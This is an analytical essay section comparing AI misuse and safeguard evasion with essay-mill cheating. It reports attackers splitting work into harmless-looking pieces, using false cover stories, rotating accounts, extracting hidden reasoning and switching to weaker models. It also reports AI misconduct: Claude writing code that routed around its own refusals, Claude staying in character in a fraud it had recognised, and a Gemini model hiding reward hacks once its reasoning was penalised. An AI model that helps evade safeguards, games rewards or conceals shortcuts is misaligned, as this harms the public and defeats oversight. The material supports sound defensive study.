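A provider can send a doubtful request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. An innocent user whose request is flagged by mistake still gets a useful answer, so the provider can tolerate more false alarms than if it refused.

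Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking ability, which suggests that the routing caught most ordinary hacking requests. In a harder test, paid testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get around the routing and found no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, meant to ensure that someone who gets just past the boundary reaches only harmless material. Researchers at Amazon later found a technique that made Fable 5 identify software weaknesses when its safeguards should have stopped it. Anthropic says this exposed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but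 also flags more innocent coding requests.

Anthropic has since reduced the number of interventions. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules for biology and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The next version, Fable 5.1, had about 60% fewer hacking-related interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool, partly because Anthropic began letting users search for software weaknesses, which the earlier rules had restricted. A drop in interventions can therefore reflect looser rules as well as a more accurate classifier.

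Fable 5 notifies users when it has switched models. Anthropic had also limited the model's usefulness for AI research without telling users, but it stopped hiding the limits within about a day of the launch, after researchers accused it of sabotage (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Hidden limits reveal less to someone testing the safeguards, but they also leave honest users with worse answers and no way to know why.

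### Verified access and restricted release

A request to test a network for weaknesses may come from someone who protects it or someone who wants to break in. A classifier often can't distinguish the two from the words alone, much as a similarity checker can't identify who wrote an essay. Providers have therefore begun to verify some users' identities.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity in February. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Anyone could get help with reviewing and fixing code. Verified defenders could also analyse malicious software and confirm reported weaknesses. A special version for authorised attacks on a client's systems required stronger verification and more control over the account. Anthropic has similar programmes for security and the life sciences. Its life sciences programme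 relaxes only the biology safeguards.

Verification should reduce false alarms for the professionals who would otherwise face most of them, but it also makes their accounts more valuable to steal. From June 2026, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use stronger login protection.

A provider can go further and give a model only to selected organisations. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of security defenders and companies that maintain critical software. This gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use a similar model, but everyone else has to do without it. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6 Astra widely in September, although OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) placed it at the "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI relied instead on stronger protections against harmful use.

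Both methods depend on what a provider can find out about its users. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, from foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

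All the measures described so far require the provider to run the model, so they don't work for an open-weight model. The developer can still try to make such a model less dangerous before releasing it by removing harmful material from its training data.

In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had cut the model's hacking skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software weaknesses. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The cuts therefore removed fewer than ten points from a gain of about 57.

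Hacking probably depends so much on general programming skill that a developer can't remove a model's hacking ability without damaging its programming ability. Removing training material might work better for a subject that depends more on specialised facts, but this test can't show that. Removal also weakens the model for everyone, including security defenders. And anyone who has downloaded the model can train it further, perhaps on the material that was removed.

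Developers can also use this method for models they run themselves. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5 and still put a probe on every request. If Anthropic finds that the model is still too capable, it can tighten the classifier the next day. Moonshot can't do that for copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

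## Evasion patterns that recur in AI misuse

AI companies publish threat reports about misuse they have detected and stopped. Six kinds of evasion in these reports resemble something in the history of contract cheating. A match is strong if the same feature of a monitor led evaders to respond in the same way in both settings. It is partial if that is only partly true or the evidence on one side is thin, and weak if the two cases merely look alike.

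### What threat reports leave out

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, propaganda, surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, and warns that they aren't typical.

The report also leaves out everyone Anthropic didn't catch. Suppose 100 operators use fake accounts and another 100 split their work into harmless-looking requests. If a provider catches half of the first group and 5% of the second, its report will describe 50 operators with fake accounts and five who split their work. The second method would seem rarer only because it is harder to detect. Threat reports are therefore good evidence that people use a method, but poor evidence of how many use it or how often it succeeds.

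Careless operators are probably overrepresented among known cases of AI misuse, because careful ones are harder to identify. Three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location from Anthropic with foreign phone numbers and rerouted internet traffic, but the people running them repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversations with Claude.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says that cases also come from partners and public sources, which can reveal misuse that the company's own systems missed. Anthropic found a political campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI, and a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. There are too few such cases to estimate how much misuse goes unnoticed. Researchers can survey students anonymously about cheating, but it would be hard to survey spies and fraudsters about misusing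 AI.

Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, which have stronger safeguards. This is hard to interpret, because the safeguards may have kept misusers away, or Anthropic may have failed to notice those who got through.

### New wording for the same request

Rewording defeats a similarity checker because the checker compares strings of text. Some people who misuse AI also reword their requests without changing their aim. One operator, whom Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Claude refused some of the requests and identified one document as material for political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability.

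The operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score radio journalists' articles, partly on political grounds. When Claude pointed out the political criteria, the operator gave them neutral names and kept the scoring system.

These cases suggest that a model's refusals depend partly on how a user phrases a request. The comparison with paraphrased essays is only partial, though, because a model also responds to meaning, which most similarity checkers ignore. Rewording a request therefore doesn't always work. One operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator settled for attributing claims to anonymous sources.

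Malicious software is a much stronger match. Antivirus programs often look for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. A program that does the same thing with different code can escape them, much as a reworded essay escapes a similarity checker. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it passed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an experimental program designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite the program's code, every hour in one version. That program was unfinished and couldn't yet break into a device. In both cases, though, the rewriting was meant to evade antivirus software, not the AI provider's monitoring.

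AI providers can look for features that stay the same when the wording changes. One man's fake-news operation in Bangladesh used a program that always requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic lists this format among the signs that could help others recognise the operation. Unchanged numbers and references help investigators trace a reworded essay in the same way.

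But an operator can easily change a format after learning that it gives them away, and businesses use templates too. The Kenyan operator used one template for both political posts and shop marketing. A monitor that recognised only the template couldn't tell the two apart, so someone would still have to read the posts.

### Work split into harmless pieces

One of the essays that Medway and colleagues bought had a similarity score of 24%, but no single source accounted for more than 3%. A marker looking for one large match would have seen nothing alarming. A monitor that judges each request separately can similarly miss misuse that is spread across several requests.

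An Iranian operator used Claude while building malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten obviously malicious requests. The operator then split the projects into ordinary-looking web development tasks spread over smaller sessions, and Anthropic's safeguards became less consistent. The operator also used free accounts registered to 16 separate one-person organisations.

A group in Yemen similarly hid the purpose of the rocket and missile guidance software it was developing with Claude, and split the work so that no session revealed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

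A provider can counter this by combining the weak evidence from a user's requests. Suppose it investigates when an attacker would be about 1,000 times as likely as an innocent user to send the same requests. If the requests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. A request with a tenth of the necessary evidence therefore has a ratio of 2, meaning an attacker is twice as likely to send it, and ten such requests have a combined ratio of 1,024. The table shows what happens if one user in 1,000 is an attacker and every request has a ratio of 2.

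| Requests considered together | Combined ratio | Chance that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 51% |

Ten requests that each fall below the threshold can reach it when the provider judges them together. If the attacker sends each one from a different account, the provider can't judge them together unless it can link the accounts, so providers try to connect accounts as well as requests.

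The calculation is too favourable to the provider because real requests aren't independent. A web developer who asks for one login page will probably ask for several, and the tenth adds little new evidence. Even with independent requests, about half of the users who reached the threshold in this example would be innocent, so a person would have to investigate before banning anyone.

A single revealing document can be better evidence of misuse than many weak signals. A Russian procurement manager used Claude for price requests, supplier searches and tender documents, and Anthropic says such work is particularly hard to detect because each request seems mundane. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, and anyone who read those briefings would no longer find the price requests mundane.

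Connecting requests is harder when nobody stores them. One platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude used a service that kept no data, which hid the content of their requests. Splitting work between companies also makes requests harder to connect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an operation may use different AI models at different stages, so one provider may see only part of it. Providers can share warnings, but they would have to reveal far more about their users to combine evidence as in the table.

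The parallel between the essay and AI cases is partial. The AI cases clearly show deliberate splitting, but the essay evidence is much thinner. The ghostwriter may simply have used many sources, as honest students do. The similarity checker also added up the small matches to produce the 24% score, and Foltýnek and colleagues found that many checkers coped well with copying from several sources.

### An innocent explanation

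Essay mills tell customers to use the essays for research only, which protects the mills from blame but has no effect on a similarity checker. People who misuse AI also give innocent explanations, but usually because an explanation can change the model's answer.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that a hacking group linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had already broken into, and Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The group then claimed to be taking part in a cybersecurity competition and received useful help. It later used the same story for other tasks, including phishing. An Iranian state-backed group posed as a student working on a final project or someone writing a paper.

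By 2026, hackers were also giving the model an expert role, such as a senior security auditor, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). These explanations work because real contestants, students and auditors ask such questions.

An explanation is less convincing if the rest of the conversation contradicts it. The Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the group's control server. The request exposed part of the group's infrastructure and helped Google disrupt the campaign.

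Google disabled both groups' accounts and other assets, and trained its models and classifiers to refuse such requests. Stricter refusals can also affect real contestants and students, and Google acknowledges that the same questions would be harmless coming from them. An alternative is to give access only to verified users, which Anthropic concludes is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Honest researchers then also have to prove who they are, and some of them may not qualify.

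The match with the mills' disclaimers is weak because only one of the two kinds of statement is aimed at a monitor, though they sound alike. A network of more than 20 dating apps is a closer parallel to essay mills. Its Chinese operator advertised the service as fully human but used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

The operator's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. The model had access only to the conversations, not to the advertising or payments, so the monitor had little evidence of fraud. A bespoke essay likewise looks legitimate on its own. The dating conversations did contain some clues. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude stayed in character.

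### Learning from refusals

A pre-submission check lets a student revise an essay until it passes. Anyone who uses an AI model can learn in a similar way, by seeing which requests it refuses and which it answers. The Chinese hacking group learned this way that its competition story worked.

Anthropic describes a much larger experiment by another AI company that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning. Companies can train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. A written record of how the stronger model reached its answers is especially useful, so Anthropic tries to keep Claude's full record hidden. The other company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting it. Most of the techniques failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

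The number of attempts matters even if each has little chance of success. Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9% of new techniques. Someone who tries 12,000 can expect to find about 12 that work, and can then use only those. The safeguard will then stop far fewer than 99.9% of that person's attempts, at least until the provider notices. A student who can check a paper three times before submitting it benefits in the same way, on a much smaller scale.

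The match is strong. Both monitors reveal their verdicts before the real attempt, and people respond by keeping only what passes.

A provider can see failed attempts on its own system, whereas a student can test an essay on a private service without the university knowing. Thousands of unusual requests are themselves a reason to investigate. But the espionage group with the self-rewriting malware was testing against other companies' security products, whose makers may not have seen the tests.

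A provider can make successful evasion less valuable instead of hiding its verdicts. Anthropic does this by having Claude summarise its reasoning before it responds. A summary is less useful for training another model, but honest users also learn less about how Claude reached its answer. Anthropic says two Chinese companies still found a way to recover the full reasoning, and it is working on further defences.

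### Many accounts and middlemen

Blocking an essay mill's website does little if the firm has others, and an AI provider has the same problem when it bans an account. The man behind the fake-news operation in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in rotation.

Anthropic attributes the largest such operation in its report to people affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who were collecting Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, and outsiders can't examine the records behind the accusation. Anthropic reports that the operation used one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved to a second pool after a ban. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts were sending nearly 3 million requests a day. That is an average of fewer than 860 per account, which might not look unusual for a business that uses AI to write software.

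Other operators use middlemen. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that services that pool many users' access can hide each user's activity from safety monitoring. One Claude account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer used it to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

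Shared accounts make it harder to add up evidence. In the earlier example, ten suspicious requests had a combined ratio of 1,024. If each ordinary request is 1% less likely to come from an attacker than from an innocent user, about 690 ordinary requests from other customers would cancel out the ten suspicious ones. The provider could avoid this by counting only flags, but a busy account collects false flags too. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of innocent requests, 20,000 innocent requests will produce about ten flags.

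When a provider blocks a stolen API key, it also cuts off the innocent customer who owns it. Businesses use these keys, which work like passwords, to connect their software to AI models. A French-speaking hacker who attacked political parties ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month, mixing the campaign's requests with those of the keys' owners.

Some middlemen cheat their own customers. One group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly supplied a different model and stole buyers' login details. Tom's Hardware reports that an underground AI service promised privacy but ran on commercial models such as Gemini. Essay mill customers run similar risks.

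Banning AI accounts closely resembles blocking essay mills' websites, more than it resembles using similarity checkers, because both remove something that is easy to replace. Researchers also exposed networks of essay mills in much the same way that AI providers expose networks of accounts, by looking for shared internet addresses and payment details.

Providers now try to ban the whole organisation behind a group of accounts. Google suggests looking for network data linked to services that pool access, and Anthropic can require users it finds suspicious to verify their identity. These measures take more investigation than banning one account, and an innocent customer who shares a network with a reseller may also have to show identification.

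Bans still don't always last. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that came back. The platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude returned within days of a ban in May 2026, and its developer was soon using subscriptions under new identities.

### Moving to another supplier

Monitoring covers only the suppliers that use it. After Australia began blocking essay mills' websites, sellers turned more to private messages, but blocking may not have been the main reason. The evidence from AI is better because some operators recorded their reasons for switching.

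The researchers' platform is the clearest example. Its developer first added a backup that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. A later version sent biology requests to more permissive models from the start, and included a test that failed if Claude received a request it would normally reject. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

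According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Zhipu also changed suppliers. It wanted to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because the safeguards made the answers less useful. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

These operators moved to other companies' models or to older ones, which their providers could still monitor. Developers cannot monitor an open-weight model running on the user's own computers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on locally installed models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the design work but did not affect the system already in use.

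Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Russian state hackers had used malware in Ukraine that relied on an open-weight model to generate commands for collecting documents from infected computers. The malware accessed the model through an online service, probably with stolen credentials, so the service's operator could in principle have monitored or blocked its requests.

Neither case shows that the operator chose an open-weight or local model to avoid monitoring. A state surveillance agency has other reasons to keep data on its own computers, and a hacker may choose whichever model is cheap and good enough. The cases therefore only partly match the displacement of essay sellers. There is good evidence that safeguards push some users towards less protected models, but these cases don't show how many choose open-weight ones for that reason.

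Blocking misuse can reduce harm even when it only pushes the user to a weaker model. Anthropic found a researcher who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Its classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using some of its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these mostly helped with data analysis and study design, and that a stronger model would have helped substantially more. This benefit will shrink if open-weight models become good enough for the same work, because users will then be able to avoid monitoring without losing much capability.

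## Where the comparison with AI misuse fails

A remedy that works against essay mills may not work against AI misuse, even where the evasion looks the same. Universities and AI providers differ in what they can see, whom they can punish and how much harm a missed case does. Some of these differences make the provider's job easier, and others make it harder.

### A supplier that can refuse

Essay mills make money by selling students help that universities forbid, and universities don't control what the mills supply. An AI provider also supplies the help, but it can refuse a request that looks like misuse or, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5, answer it with a weaker model.

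This is probably the provider's biggest advantage, but the provider has to use it. Chegg banned cheating, but its experts still answered exam questions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons didn't run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A company can identify its contractors, so the gap was probably less dangerous than it would have been with anonymous customers. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026, and outsiders would have struggled to discover it.

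Open-weight models remove the advantage, because nobody is in a position to refuse. They may even be harder to deal with than essay mills, because a regulator can fine a mill or block its website, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, explains that hosting websites can remove a model. This deters many casual users but not someone determined to find another copy.

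Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards fairly easily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore warns against relying on prevention alone once a model is public, and calls for tools that trace harmful models to their origin. Many specialised biology tools are already public. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23% of the best-performing tools had a high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

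A refusal can still delay misuse. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If dangerous abilities spread at the same pace, a refusal by a leading closed model delays comparable help from an open-weight one by less than a year. That may be long enough to repair a piece of software, but probably not to change how an industry checks its customers.

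### Seeing the work but not its use

A university knows what a student did with an essay, because the offence is handing it in, but it usually doesn't know how the student produced it. An AI provider sees the requests, drafts and corrections that universities try to reconstruct from version histories and keystrokes, but often doesn't see what the user does with the answer. For example, a shop and a fraudster could send identical polite emails asking someone to confirm a payment.

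An AI provider sees the work early and can stop a project before it does any harm. But it doesn't see how the output is used, which helps evaders, particularly when the text is harmless and only the purpose is criminal. This problem may shrink as people use AI models as agents, because the provider sees more of what the user is doing when a model sends the emails or runs the code itself.

Other companies can also check the parts of a misuse attempt that the AI provider can't see. Bengio and colleagues describe DNA suppliers that screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences and check who is buying. A supplier doesn't need to know whether the customer consulted an AI model, so its check works just as well if the customer used an open-weight model. But the check depends on the supplier taking part, much as a watermark depends on the AI provider taking part.

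### What a ban costs

Students enrol under their own names, pay fees and risk losing a degree, while someone who misuses AI may risk only an account they can easily replace. In Becker's formula, the penalty is therefore large for the student and close to zero for the account holder, which makes AI misuse harder to deter.

A banned user still loses some time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit, and this one is for an imaginary provider. The provider pays testers to get forbidden answers and records how long they take. Whenever it would have banned a tester, it adds to their recorded time instead. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite the provider's identity checks.

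Suppose a novice would send Q requests a day to an unprotected model, and the safeguards cost the novice E(r) days in total by the time r requests have succeeded. The model assumes that

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

In other words, safeguards don't make a project impossible. They make it slower, and some people give up.

For example, suppose a harmful project needs 100 answers and a novice asks for five a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. The safeguards add 25 days of searching for ways past the classifiers and 15 days of replacing banned accounts, for a total of 60. Suppose also that 30% of the people who start would persist for 20 days, 12% for 45 days and 6% for 60 days. The safeguards then cut the share who finish from 30% to 6%. Without identity checks, opening a new account would take only minutes,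 and 12% would finish. The checks therefore halve the number of people who finish in this example, even though the only punishment is a ban.

The figures are invented, and a well-funded group could pay someone else to do the waiting.

### Thousands of attempts

A student might submit thirty assignments in a degree, usually with one chance at each, while a program can send an AI provider thousands of requests in a day. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and someone who made 100 attempts would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing every time.

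That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because a safeguard that blocks the first 90 attempts may well block the next ten. The update also gives the figure alongside results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database to hijack someone else's AI agent, so it may not apply to users who ask for forbidden help themselves. Still, the number of attempts gives evaders a much larger advantage in AI misuse than in contract cheating.

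The provider's main advantage is that it can learn from the attempts it sees. The imaginary provider in Clymer and colleagues' safety case retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on new tricks. It pays people to report them, and buys them on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. A trick that works on Monday may therefore fail on Wednesday, before the user has all the answers the project needs, whereas a student usually has nothing more to worry about once an essay has passed.

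But evaders can also practise where the provider can't see them. Bengio and colleagues warn that people may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. This would be like running an essay through a private similarity checker. However, a weakness in one model won't always exist in another.

### When one miss is enough

Most of the harm from contract cheating comes from its volume. One bought essay can matter, as in Curtis's example of the nurse, but its effects are usually limited. If a university catches half the bought essays, it prevents roughly half the harm.

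With the most serious AI misuse, a single success may be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers the possibility that individuals or small groups with limited resources could use AI to obtain chemical or biological weapons. The table compares 350 bought essays with 20 would-be attackers. It assumes that the monitor stops or misses each attacker independently of the others, and that every attacker it misses succeeds.

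| Share stopped | Bought essays missed | Chance that at least one attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 175 | over 99.9% |
| 95% | about 18 | 64% |
| 99% | about 4 | 18% |
| 99.9% | fewer than 1 | 2% |

Imperfect monitoring is much less useful against these attackers than against bought essays. A university that caught half its bought essays would be doing about ten times better than universities do now, while an AI provider that stopped half of the attackers would have achieved almost nothing.

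However, the table's last assumption is extreme, because people who get answers from an AI model can still fail for many reasons. Suppose each attacker has only a 1% chance of success even with the model's help. The chance of at least one success is then 18% without a monitor and 9.5% with one that stops half the attackers, so the monitor prevents roughly half the expected harm. How much a partial monitor helps therefore depends on how likely a missed attacker is to succeed.

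The evidence on whether AI helps people acquire biological weapons is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that early studies found little or no help from AI, but these studies were small and used models that are now outdated. In a more recent study, models without safeguards helped substantially more than the internet alone on tasks that stand in for acquiring such a weapon. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

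In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons of these kinds as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new ones, which could do far more damage than COVID-19, as low but with substantial uncertainty. These ratings take Anthropic's safeguards into account, so they don't show that a provider could do without safeguards. Anthropic was also judging its own products, and the outside review encourages it to have independent experts assess the risks.

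A provider may also have time to correct a failure. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone suddenly found a trick that defeated every safeguard. In their example, the risk took three months to reach the limit, because novices needed weeks or months to carry out a project. The simulated provider allowed itself one month to fix the problem or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain numbers and acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause great harm.

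Most of the misuse that providers report, such as fraud and propaganda, does much of its harm through repetition, as contract cheating does. A provider that stopped half the fraud on its system would probably prevent a good part of the losses. Universities' experience is therefore more useful for this kind of misuse than for weapons.

### Who can be put off

In Rigby and colleagues' experiment, students became less willing to buy an essay when the risk of detection or the penalty rose. AI companies' threat reports describe very different people. WDBO, an American news outlet, reports that Anthropic found misuse by spyware vendors, politically motivated individuals and state-sponsored groups. Someone who runs a propaganda campaign for a government is doing a job and may be praised for persistence that would get a student expelled, so results about deterring students probably don't apply to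 such people.

But threat reports leave out people who asked once, were refused and gave up, and there could be many of them. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards even from an open-weight model. A little inconvenience may deter these users more than a severe penalty would. Experts still disagree about whether AI's dangerous abilities mainly help novices or people who already have expertise. Inconvenience would prevent more harm if these abilities mainly help novices.

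Having fewer evaders can also help the monitor. An AI provider that identifies one organisation can sometimes close thousands of accounts, whereas a university that catches a student stops only that student's cheating. The provider can spend weeks on such a case, which a university could hardly do for every suspicious essay.

### The same question from different people

Submitting a bought essay as one's own is misconduct whatever its topic. But a question about software security or biology may be legitimate from one person and dangerous from another, and a classifier often can't distinguish the two cases from the wording alone.

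Honest people ask some of the same questions as criminals, so evaders can hide among them and mistakes are more harmful to everyone else. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask a certain question is a criminal. Refusing everyone denies 999 honest people an answer, which is worthwhile only if the harm from answering the criminal is more than 999 times the benefit of answering one honest person. That might be true of a question about making a virus more dangerous, but it is much less likely for a routine question about software. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* gives the example of AI agents that find weaknesses before attackers do. Rules strict enough to stop the attackers could also slow down the people who build these agents.

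Providers can partly solve this by verifying some users, so that they don't have to judge those users' requests by the words alone. The contrast with universities has also weakened, because an essay written with AI may be acceptable in one course and misconduct in another. Some students in Newton's survey didn't know whether what they had done was allowed. But a university can look up the rule for the course, while a provider can't look up what a user intends.

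### No exam for intent

A university that can't tell who wrote an essay can test the student again under supervision, because it mainly wants to know what the student has learned. An AI provider wants to know what a user will do, which no test can show. If it asks, a dishonest user will give an innocent answer. Identity checks can confirm that a user is a security engineer, but not that the user is honest.

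This is perhaps the hardest difference to overcome, since secure assessment is universities' best answer to undetectable essays. The closest substitute is to protect the people and systems that a misuser would attack. Like an exam, this works without anyone having to prove where the work came from. Bengio and colleagues list measures such as requiring more than one proof of identity at login, keeping backups offline and storing vaccines. A company with good offline backups can restore its files without paying a ransom, whether or not an AI model helped write the malware.

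Defences against AI-related harm are less reliable than an exam. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well they work, and cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology. A student who fails an exam can usually study and sit it again, but if a hospital's defences fail, patients may be harmed before anyone finds out.

### Evasion without an evader

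A monitor can also miss bad behaviour when no person is trying to hide it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised a model's written reasoning when it revealed shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's full safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). As with students who reword copied text, the penalty removed the visible sign more than the behaviour. But students know the rule and choose to hide what they did, whereas training reinforces whatever earns a better score, so this result can happen without any intention to deceive.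 The remedy also differs, because Google can stop penalising the written reasoning, but a university can't remove a student's reason to hide copying.
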